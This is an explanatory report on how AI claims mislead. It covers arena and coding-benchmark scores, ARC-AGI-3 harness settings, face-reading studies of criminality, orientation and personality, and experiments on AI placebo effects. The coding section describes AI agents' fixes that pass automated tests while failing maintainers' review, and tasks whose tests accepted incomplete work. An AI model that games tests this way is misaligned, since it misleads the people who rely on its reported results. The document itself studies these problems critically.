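Real differences between versions of a model can affect scores more than luck does. When Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model, one scored 1059 and the other 1097. LMArena thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a fair defence if the company then releases the winning version. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, rose to second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the arena may have been "optimized for conversationality"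 and different from the one available to the public, in which case its score was a poor measure of the public version.

Companies may also tune models to the tastes of arena voters. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions built to resemble the site's. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the arena's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment does not show a gain in human votes.

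Neither side was neutral, since most of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. But it agreed that when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. LMArena thereby conceded that selecting among versions can affect a score, at least temporarily.

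### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each, and automated tests check it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited the results to show their models' progress. A reader could easily take a 60% score to mean that the model can do 60% of such work.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 by human programmers. The maintainers were not told which fixes came from AI. Most of the AI fixes had passed the automated tests, and the projects had already accepted all the human ones. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR treats the other 32% as a sign of how much reviewers vary, and divides every acceptance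 rate by 0.68. A 34% acceptance rate therefore becomes 50%.

Even with this allowance, the automated tests gave scores 24 points higher on average than the maintainers did. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some were merely untidy, while others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing. The estimate was 50 minutes when judged by the automated tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both estimates are unstable because few of the benchmark's tasks are long, but the gap between them is large.

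The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a fix after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to models from late 2026.

Maintainers sometimes accept AI-written fixes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 accepted fixes that AI agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen did, but nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

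*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark that tries to build the maintainers' standards into the score. Maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them reject a fix. A fix with any of those faults scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, so a marketing department or a critic could accurately quote very different figures. Cognition, which made the benchmark, also sells a coding agent. The benchmark has since moved to version 2.0, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes, so these scores do not show the current state of the art.

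Sometimes the tests themselves are faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and design problems, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents and a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers had identified 249.

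Some of these tasks had tests that rejected correct work because they required details missing from the instructions. Other tests accepted incomplete work. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. The true success rate could be higher or lower than the published figure.

Auditors sometimes disagree about what counts as a broken task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed.

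### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. The same model scored 70.3% on the foundation's standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

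A game takes many moves, and the model receives a new request for each one. The two setups differ in what they carry over from one request to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup keeps whatever notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. With GPT-6 Astra, the version released in September, the adapted setup raised the score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000.

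OpenAI had already argued that the standard setup was unfair to its models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company said it had been puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

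The right score to use depends on the claim. A developer building a product on OpenAI's service can switch on the same settings, so 100% is the more relevant figure for that developer. Someone comparing companies needs scores from the same setup. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Comparing that with 100% would put OpenAI's model well ahead, although it scores lower than Anthropic's when both are tested the same way.

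The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* accuses OpenAI of declaring that artificial general intelligence had arrived based on the 99.9% score. Any such declaration would be an overclaim with either setup, because the test consists of puzzle games. But the headline understates the model's contribution, since the software around it supplied memory and the model still had to work out the games.

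Most of the progress since March came without the adapted setup. Scores on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, a gain of about 70 points, compared with the 30 points that the adapted setup adds. The standard setup did change slightly in that time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, which announced a then-record 1.5%, mentions a revised prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward, but this probably doesn't explain much of the rise. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning team in a separate contest for open-source programs that can run offline reached 72.56%.

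### The opposite mistake

Researchers who dislike hype can overcorrect, as Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued in his 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He wrote that researchers in language processing often described their field's failures in ways that made current systems sound weaker than they were. They would cite old studies of weak models as if the findings applied to the latest ones, or treat mistakes on questions chosen to trip models up as typical of ordinary performance.

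One of Bowman's examples was a 2017 study in which adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage made reading-comprehension programs give wrong answers. Later papers still cited this result as a limit of the technology, even after newer models had become much better at ignoring the added sentence. Bowman thought that such outdated claims would undermine researchers' credibility when they warned about real harms, and would leave society less prepared for more powerful systems.

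Underclaiming, like hype, goes beyond the evidence, and the same audit can detect it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been poor evidence that it could not solve unfamiliar problems. The broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro marked some correct programs as failures. Citing METR's 24-point gap as a fact about the models of December 2026 is the mistake Bowman described, since the study did not include those models.

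Benchmark scores loosely track useful ability. METR's time estimate based on maintainers' judgments rose from 2 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 8 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so programmers could see some of the improvement that the tests had recorded. But GPT-5 had a lower maintainer-based estimate than Claude Opus 4, even though it did better on the automated tests.

Evidence from outside benchmarks supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that programmers made to OpenAI's Codex software between April 2025 and June 2026, and asked AI models how long each would take an experienced engineer working without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates come from AI, and OpenAI's staff may be unusually good at using AI tools. Still, the project accepted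 these changes, and the AI progress reflected in rising coding scores probably contributed to them.

### Whether anyone believed the claims

An audit can show that a claim went beyond what was tested, but not that anyone outside research believed it. Martínez compared GPT-4 with different groups of candidates and did not ask lawyers or their clients how they had interpreted "top 10%". Some may have taken it as a reason to trust the model with legal work, while others may have discounted it, as buyers do in the economic models when they expect every seller to exaggerate.

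Users were confused by Maverick's second place on the arena because they had tried the model and did not find it that good. People who can test a product in a few minutes have some protection against a flattering score. A hospital or an employer may need months to discover that a system makes too many mistakes, and may have signed a contract by then.

ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model came out, so anyone who saw the 99.9% could have looked up the 62.7%. But only research on the audience can establish how many people did, and whether the lower score changed what they expected or bought.

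## Studies that claim to read character from faces

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from facial or bodily appearance, is far older than AI. Babylonian scholars looked for omens in faces, Aristotle thought that features could reveal character, and in the late 1700s the Swiss writer Johann Kaspar Lavater made the practice fashionable across Europe. According to *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, an 1898 report encouraged British teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children by asking, for example, whether a child looked "stupid or bright". In Italy, Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by the structure of their faces. Andrews, Smart and Birhane argue in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) that such ideas helped to justify slavery and forced sterilisation, and that they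 lost public favour only with the fall of the Nazi regime.

Machine learning has revived physiognomy in a form that researchers can test. They collect photographs of people whose traits they think they know, train software on some of the pictures and see how well it labels the rest. The software usually does better than chance, and sometimes much better. The dispute is over whether a high score shows that software can read the trait from a face, because it can score well even when the trait isn't visible in anyone's face.

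### Convicts' portraits and company portraits

Wu and Zhang (2016) gathered ID-style photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, nearly half of them convicted criminals, and trained four programs to tell the two groups apart. The best, a neural network, classified about 89.5% of the men correctly. Wu and Zhang wrote that the programs "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

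The convicts' photographs were government ID portraits, while most of the non-criminals' came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and real estate companies, which have a reason to choose pictures in which their staff look approachable. A program could therefore score well by learning to recognise the look of company website photographs. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, who study machine learning and the psychology of faces, noticed white collars and hints of a smile among the non-criminals.

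Wu and Zhang answered their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They had cropped the pictures to the face, so the programs could not have used collars as a cue. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminals' pictures, only somewhat more relaxed faces. But a photographer can easily produce a more relaxed face, and Wu and Zhang admit that they did not control for these faint differences in expression.

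They had also checked whether the programs were just memorising a small sample. When they assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" at random, no program did better than chance. This is fair evidence that the original two sets of pictures differed, but not that the men differed in character, because shuffling the labels would also hide a difference between government and company photography.

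Two of their concessions are more damaging. They had no data on the men's social class, and they guess that the programs would do worse if class were controlled for. They also call it "a serious oversight" to have treated a court conviction as the truth about a person. If police and judges are more suspicious of certain faces, a program trained on convictions will learn to predict whom courts convict.

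Wu and Zhang chose criminals because they expected criminals to be easy to distinguish if character showed in the face at all, so a low score would have counted against physiognomy. That is reasonable, but a high score would not confirm physiognomy, since class, photography and biased courts could each produce one.

### Dating profiles

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's 2018 study of sexual orientation had a better source of labels, because people had stated their own orientation. The researchers took photographs of white Americans from dating sites and Facebook and used a neural network built for face recognition to turn each face into a list of numbers. They then trained a simpler model to predict orientation from those numbers. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018) gives the model's AUROC as 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women from a single photograph, and 0.91 and 0.83 from five. People who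 judged the same photographs scored 0.61 and 0.54.

Wang and Kosinski thought the explanation might be hormone levels before birth, which they believed made gay men's faces more feminine and lesbians' faces more masculine. A second program, which used only the position and shape of facial features, scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The outline of the face alone gave 0.75 and 0.63. They considered grooming an unlikely explanation because the outline of a face is hard to change.

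Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov pointed out that camera angle can easily change the outline of a face, as when a selfie taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead. Wang and Kosinski's composite pictures also suggested that straight women wore more makeup than lesbians, and that gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people. The three critics then surveyed people about their grooming and habits. The answers to eight yes-or-no questions predicted women's sexual orientation with an AUROC of 0.70, about as well as the neural network had from a photograph.

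Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, without limiting them by race or country. The neural network scored 68% for men and 77% for women. Some of the other tests contradicted the critics. Head angle was not related to sexual orientation in these pictures, and the programs still worked after Leuner controlled for glasses and facial hair. When the critics supplied portraits of themselves posed to look "more gay" or "more straight", the programs' classifications didn't change.

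Leuner's last program is harder to reconcile with the hormone theory. It used pictures so blurred that little remained except the main colours of the face and its immediate background, yet it scored 63% for men and 72% for women, only five points below the full network in each case. Blurring leaves some information about the person, such as skin tone, so this doesn't prove that the programs were using the background. But the jaw was barely visible in these pictures, so the scores are poor support for a theory about jaws. Leuner concludes that dating photographs carry a lot of information about orientation, and leaves open how much comes from the face and how much from grooming, presentation and lifestyle.

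### Volunteers who rated themselves

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) had 12,447 volunteers fill in a Big Five questionnaire and upload a total of 31,367 photographs of themselves. They trained neural networks on most of the pictures and tested them on 1,245 people whose pictures they had held back.

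The correlation between the predicted and self-reported scores ranged from 0.14, for women's openness, to 0.36, for men's conscientiousness. Squaring these correlations shows that the predicted scores accounted for between 2% and 13% of the variation in how people described themselves. Given two random people, the software correctly picked the one with the higher score on a trait 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

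Kachur and colleagues, several of whom worked for private companies, call these correlations modest and say that photographs can hardly replace ordinary personality tests. They also regard a photograph someone chose to upload as a piece of behaviour. A conscientious person may take more care over the lighting, and the software can detect that without using any information about bone structure.

One of their tables suggests that the software's errors in measuring the five traits are not just random noise. Agreeableness and openness were positively correlated in people's self-ratings (about 0.2) but negatively correlated in the software's predictions (about −0.3 for men and −0.2 for women). Noise alone would weaken the correlation, not reverse it.

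### The Photo Big 5

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious of these studies, applies an updated version of the same software to the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates. It compares the resulting scores, called the "Photo Big 5", with the graduates' careers, and reports that the scores predict school rank, pay and promotion about as well as race, attractiveness and educational background do.

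In the March 2025 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues began with 235,930 people who had graduated from 110 leading American business schools since 2000. LinkedIn had pictures of 146,326 of them, and the software could process 109,555. The researchers kept the 96,909 whose first job was in the United States. Kachur's team had by then collected data from 128,453 volunteers. The software uses separate networks for men and women and gives each face five scores between 0 and 1.

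Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, acknowledges that none of the graduates took a personality test for the study. A high conscientiousness score means only that a graduate's photograph resembles those of volunteers who called themselves conscientious. The researchers also did not know what anyone earned. Revelio Labs, which supplied the career data, estimates pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, so the results are about the kinds of jobs people held.

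On their own, the five scores account for 0.1% of the variation in school rank among men and 1.2% among women. For pay, the researchers give a more impressive figure. They use the scores to predict each graduate's pay, rank the graduates by that prediction, and compare the top fifth, whom they describe as having "desirable" personalities, with the bottom fifth. The gap shrinks as they add controls:

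| What the comparison takes into account | Pay gap, men | Pay gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| And race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| And attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| And age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| And business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

Among men, more than half of the gap disappears in the third row, which adds controls including blur, glasses, facial expression, apparent age, signs of Photoshop and a computer's rating of attractiveness. Much of what first looked like an effect of personality was therefore related to how good the man or the picture looked. Critics of face-reading would expect this, although a gap of about 4% remains with every control included.

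For men, 4.3% of the average starting pay is about $6,700. The middle half of the men earned between $89,000 and $179,000 by Revelio's estimates. A rough calculation suggests that, with pay varying this much, a man from the "desirable" fifth would out-earn a man from the bottom fifth only about 52% of the time.

Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation in careers remains unexplained, but argue that employers already use measures that are just as weak. The pay gap they link to personality read from men's faces is about the same as the gap associated with attending a school nine places higher in the rankings, and larger than the 3.5% difference between Black and white men in the sample. The argument is fair for averages, and a company that hires thousands of people might profit from a small average difference. But "comparable to race" is a modest claim, because race is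 a very poor predictor of what a particular MBA graduate will earn.

Another weakness of the "desirable" comparison is that the researchers weight the five scores by fitting them to the pay data, so even random scores would produce some gap. In the main sample, that gap would be only about 1% for men and 2% for women, so chance can't explain the result. The paper also reports a gap of about 16% among 217 women from top schools, although none of their five scores had a statistically significant relationship with pay. Random scores could easily produce a gap that large in such a small sample.

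Two findings support the researchers' interpretation. For 273 people, the researchers had two photographs taken about eight years apart on average, and the scores from the two were fairly similar. The results also partly match questionnaire studies, in which conscientious people do better at school and at work. But bone structure, skin colour and social class are as stable over eight years as personality. The match with questionnaire studies is also inconsistent between men and women. A high conscientiousness score went with faster pay growth for men and slower growth for women, and a high agreeableness score went with better schools for men and worse ones for women.

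The controls omit haircut, makeup, dental care and family wealth, which leaves room for other explanations. The researchers inferred race from names and photographs. For the students whose records they could check, the correlation with self-reported race ranged from 0.51 to 0.77, so some racial differences probably remain in the results. Employers may also simply prefer certain faces. *When Does Beauty Pay?*, a separate study of MBA graduates, found that attractive graduates earned 2.4% more after 15 years. A computer's rating of attractiveness may miss part of what employers respond to, and the missed part could appear in the data as "personality".

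Guenzel and colleagues leave the question of cause to other researchers and say their work is not an argument for screening job applicants by face. They worry that such screening would penalise people for features they can't change and give them less reason to work on their personalities, since the improvement might not show in their faces. But the 2025 abstract called the scores "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes". The 2026 abstract drops that claim and warns about the growing use of such scores in industry. Knowledge at Wharton's summary, which was partly written by AI, still says the traits "strongly predict career outcomes".

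### Labels that record an opinion

Software can also appear to read character when it has only learned what other people think of someone. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, trained a program to assign faces to the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs personality test. The faces belonged to public figures, and the labels came from a website where people vote on each figure's type. The program chose the winning type for 26% of the 216 people in the test, well above the 6% expected from random guessing. But if voters think that stern-looking actors are introverts, the program will learn to call them introverts too. The paper does describe its predictions as *apparent* personality, but its title is easier to misread.

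Andrews and colleagues give worse examples. One team reported 89.5% accuracy at sorting pictures of faces from the web into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal", but didn't explain how it knew each person's true category. Another reported high accuracy at detecting lies in video interviews after testing its system on four people.

Small studies can also find patterns by luck. McGill University gives the example of testing 18 personality factors on small sets of photographs. If none of the factors is visible in faces and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is about 60%. Luck of this kind can't explain Kachur's results, which came from more than a thousand people whose photographs weren't used to train the software.

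The clearest evidence that software can score highly without detecting a real trait comes from AI-generated faces, which don't belong to real people. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, published in October 2026, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each of 1,002 such faces look "gay" or "straight" in combination with one of four ethnic labels. They told the models not to add people, flags or symbols. Google's model almost never refused. OpenAI's still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five attempts, depending on the set of faces, and was more likely to refuse when the request included "gay".

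The same two models consistently declined to say whether a person was gay or straight when shown a single face from a set of 150, usually on the grounds that appearance cannot reveal sexual orientation. When Datta and colleagues showed them two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, the models refused more than 90% of the time.

Datta and colleagues then trained separate programs to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The programs were right 83% to 88% of the time, but did no better than chance when both sets of pictures came from the same kind of request. The result held when they controlled for background and expression. Since the people in the pictures don't exist, they have no sexual orientation, and the programs must have been detecting the image models' stereotypes. This shows that such a score is possible when there is no trait to find, though it doesn't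 prove that Wang and Kosinski's network was also detecting stereotypes when it judged real people.

### Why accuracy on pairs looks so good

When a trait is rare, most of a face-reading program's flags can be wrong. Suppose 5% of people have a trait, and a program flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 1,000 people, it flags 40 of the 50 with the trait and 190 of the other 950, so only about 17% of the people it flags have the trait.

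A test on pairs makes the same program look much better. Each pair contains one person with the trait and one without, so the trait's rarity doesn't affect the result. If the program's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, it would give the higher score to the person with the trait in about 88% of pairs. A seller could then advertise the software as "88% accurate" even though five out of six people it flags don't have the trait.

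Wang and Kosinski's 0.81 for men also measures how often the program ranked the gay man higher in a pair of one gay and one straight man. On the same assumption, the program could classify about 73% of gay men and 73% of straight men correctly. If 5% of men were gay, only about 13% of the men it flagged as gay would be gay. Yet Leuner, who replicated the study, writes that the program determined men's orientation "81% of the time", and Andrews and two colleagues, who criticize the study, call the figure 81% accuracy. A journalist or a buyer could easily make the same mistake.

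Wu and Zhang calculated the chance that a man flagged by their network is a criminal. They assumed that 0.36% of people in China are criminals, that the network flags 89% of them, and that it wrongly flags 7% of everyone else. Under these assumptions, the chance is 4.39%. They meant this to reassure people who feared that the police would use the network, and said that they strongly opposed any practical use of it.

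The calculation is less reassuring to people who might be targeted. In the example with 1,000 people, those flagged are more than three times as likely to have the trait as the average person. Datta and colleagues note that six UN member states still punish same-sex activity with death. Such a government may not mind wrongly accusing 190 people.

People also tend to ignore base rates when they look at a face. Leuner describes a 2010 study by Christopher Olivola and Todorov, who found that people believed about 90% of the population was heterosexual. But website users who guessed sexual orientation from photographs answered "heterosexual" only 60% of the time.

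### The wider objections

Todorov called AI face-reading "morally abhorrent" and argued that merely discussing it could encourage repressive governments to try it, even if it doesn't work. Kosinski had already argued in the original study that policymakers and gay people needed to know about a risk they might already face. Both arguments have some force, but Kosinski's depends on the software working on real populations, and the dating-site results don't show that it does. A warning that exaggerates what the software can do may also help its sellers, as Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype" suggests.

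Wu and Zhang defend the whole line of research by arguing that machine learning is neutral and that software trained on unbiased labels can be used to detect human prejudice. That could work for traits with a reliable record. For criminality, unbiased labels would require a list of everyone who has committed a crime, including those the police never caught, and no such list exists.

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) call on lawmakers to ban physiognomic AI, which they define broadly as the use of software to infer or rank people's character, abilities, protected status or future from their bodies or behaviour. They want the law to treat it as inherently unfair and deceptive. They argue that sorting people by appearance is oppressive even when the sorting is accurate. They also say that these systems predict no better than random number generators, but that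 claim is too strong, because Leuner's replication and Kachur's tests both found results above chance. The moral argument doesn't depend on that claim, and anyone who relies on it will have a weaker case if the software improves.

Andrews and colleagues concentrate on the reasoning, objecting that researchers treat an accurate prediction as evidence for a theory of what caused it, as Wang and Kosinski did with hormones. In antiquity, the physician Galen similarly criticised physiognomists for reporting which features went with which characters without ever explaining why. Andrews and colleagues also dispute Kachur's suggestion that neural networks avoid the unreliability of human judges, because the volunteers who rated themselves were human judges too.

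An employer might answer that a prediction can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. That is true as long as the pattern lasts. Skull shape is hard to change, but a pattern based on lighting or grooming would weaken as soon as applicants learned which photographs scored well. Guenzel and colleagues themselves expect that people may start to alter their pictures, or even have cosmetic surgery, if facial scoring becomes common. The cause therefore matters even to a buyer who only wants predictions. (A later section covers the companies that have sold facial analysis to employers.)

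### Age has a right answer

Using this technology to estimate age is more defensible than using it to judge character, because there is good reason to expect age to show in a face and the estimate can be checked against a birth certificate. A comparable test of conscientiousness would first require agreement on who is conscientious. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests age estimation software on official photographs. In 2024 it reported that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years, though errors were usually larger for women's faces.

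Age estimates still need a margin for error. Software that is typically wrong by three years can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so a shop that must refuse customers under 18 might ask for identification from anyone it estimates to be under 25. Since the software's error is known, the shop can work out how large the margin should be.

The Photo Big 5 data show why it helps to have an answer that can be checked. The youngest apparent age in the photographs was three for both male and female MBA graduates. Either the age software was badly wrong or some profile pictures showed children. An age of three is obviously wrong for an MBA graduate, but the personality software scored those pictures too, and nothing about the scores would have revealed the problem.

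### Did AI's other successes make these claims believable?

AI's success at recognising faces encouraged some of the researchers. Wu and Zhang wrote that once software could match or beat people at face recognition, it became "irresistible" to try to detect criminality. They also stressed that a computer has no emotions or prejudices and is not affected by poor sleep. Guenzel and colleagues present their work as part of a broader trend of businesses using facial recognition for purposes such as dating and targeted marketing. But recognising a face means matching two pictures of the same person, and success at that is not evidence that a face reveals whether someone is honest.

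There is much less evidence about the public. Andrews and colleagues argue that hype about machine learning directly encourages its misuse, but they don't measure whether the hype changes anyone's beliefs. Individual readers have reacted differently. A Marginal Revolution blogger reported reading the paper on the Photo Big 5 and being impressed (*AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, 2025). Gizmodo placed the same research in an "AI phrenology portfolio", a reference to the old practice of reading character from the skull. AI's involvement may make such a claim less believable to some readers.

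Many people would probably believe that faces reveal character even if AI weren't involved. Lavater's readers did, and *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* links the belief today to a general habit of trusting intuition. None of these studies separated that habit from the influence of AI. An experimenter could do so by showing everyone the same claim about faces, attributing it to AI for a random half and to a psychologist for the rest, and comparing how many in each group believed it.

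## Experiments on how claims change belief and buying

When people hear that a product uses AI, they tend to expect better results from it, but they are often less willing to buy it. Researchers have found both effects in experiments, often by changing only the product's description. Publicity can therefore raise expectations without increasing sales.

### Help that isn't there

Patients often feel better after taking a sugar pill they believe is medicine. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect with AI in two online experiments where people unscrambled words against the clock.

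In the first experiment, 255 people worked through the same 20 puzzles. The researchers told one group that they would get no help. They told a second group that the software would choose easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would watch them through their webcams, read their heart rate and expressions, and adjust the difficulty. Nobody actually got any help. People told about the error-based system expected to do better than those told they would get no help, and afterwards they still thought they had. The webcam description had no statistically significant effect on how well people expected to do or thought they had done. All three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

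The webcam story worked better in the second experiment, where each of 75 people did 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their forecast for the AI was almost exactly right, but they underestimated how well they would do alone. Someone who compared only the expected and actual results with the AI would have found no expectation gap, even though the AI did nothing.

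After doing the puzzles, people still rated their own performance higher with the sham AI than without it. Both ratings had fallen from before the puzzles, by about the same amount. This is a reason to be careful with customer testimonials. People who expected more from the AI also tended to do relatively better with it (a correlation of 0.28), which could mean that confidence helps. But half the participants used the AI in their second round, when practice could have raised both their expectations and their scores.

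Some computer mice sold as "AI-assisted" merely have a button that opens a chatbot. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) also tested false AI descriptions, this time of a mouse. In the study, 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary office mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, a mouse with predictive AI, and a mouse with AI that used readings from a sensor on the hand. The researchers staged a small set-up error to make the supposed software more convincing.

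The students rated how well they expected to do with each version compared with the others, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). They gave the plain mouse 3.6 and both AI versions about 5.6, a large effect. Their speed, accuracy and workload ratings hardly changed. Usability ratings did not improve, and the sensor version got the lowest average. Yet in interviews students called the predictive version "smoother" and "faster", and one liked not having to make such large hand movements. None suspected a deception. A sample of 28 could easily miss a small effect on performance.

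The students had good reason to expect more, because a researcher had just told them the software would correct jerky movements. They might have been more sceptical of an advertisement.

### Why a warning barely helped

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a negative description of an AI system lowers people's expectations of it. In a laboratory, 64 people tried to identify a letter that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. About half had read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The rest had read that it had made performance worse, raised stress and was unreliable. Everyone did the task with the system supposedly on and supposedly off, while wearing electrodes that were said to guide it.

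Both groups thought they did better with the AI. The average of their forecasts and later estimates was about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. The negative description made no clear difference. Kloft and colleagues conclude that people already have a general belief in AI, and that a description of one system does little to change it.

Some participants may not have absorbed the warning. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who didn't have to do this expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who did expected about three more, which was not a statistically significant difference, but they still expected the AI to make them faster. The description also said that the system would adapt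 the task to the user's stress, which sounds helpful even if the system has performed poorly. A warning can therefore lower expectations, but small print under a bold claim probably won't.

The laboratory participants also performed slightly better with the sham AI on, responding 7 milliseconds faster and with 90.1% accuracy instead of 89.4%. This is weak evidence that belief in AI improves performance, because only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, and the doubters gained as much speed as the believers. Practice made a bigger difference, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

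### Guessing what else a model can do

People can form false expectations of a model even when nobody has exaggerated, because they see it answer one question well and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's estimate of the chance that it will get another right.

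Such guesses work fairly well for people, because someone who can do advanced calculus can nearly always do basic calculus. They can fail for a language model, in which case a more capable model may serve its user worse. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models (the question counts are added here). Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. A user tries both, sees that A is only good for arithmetic, and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The user then sees B solve an advanced problem, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each in arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. B gets 200 right and the 100 basic calculus questions wrong.

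B can do everything A can do and more, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for A. B gives 100 more right answers than A but also 100 wrong ones, so it is the worse choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To see how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples from an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions they changed nothing, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change minds. Some of the guesses were badly wrong. For example, when Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about household spending and saving, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

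The researchers used these answers to predict what people would believe about eight language models. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched the predicted beliefs best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when wrong answers mattered far more than right ones.

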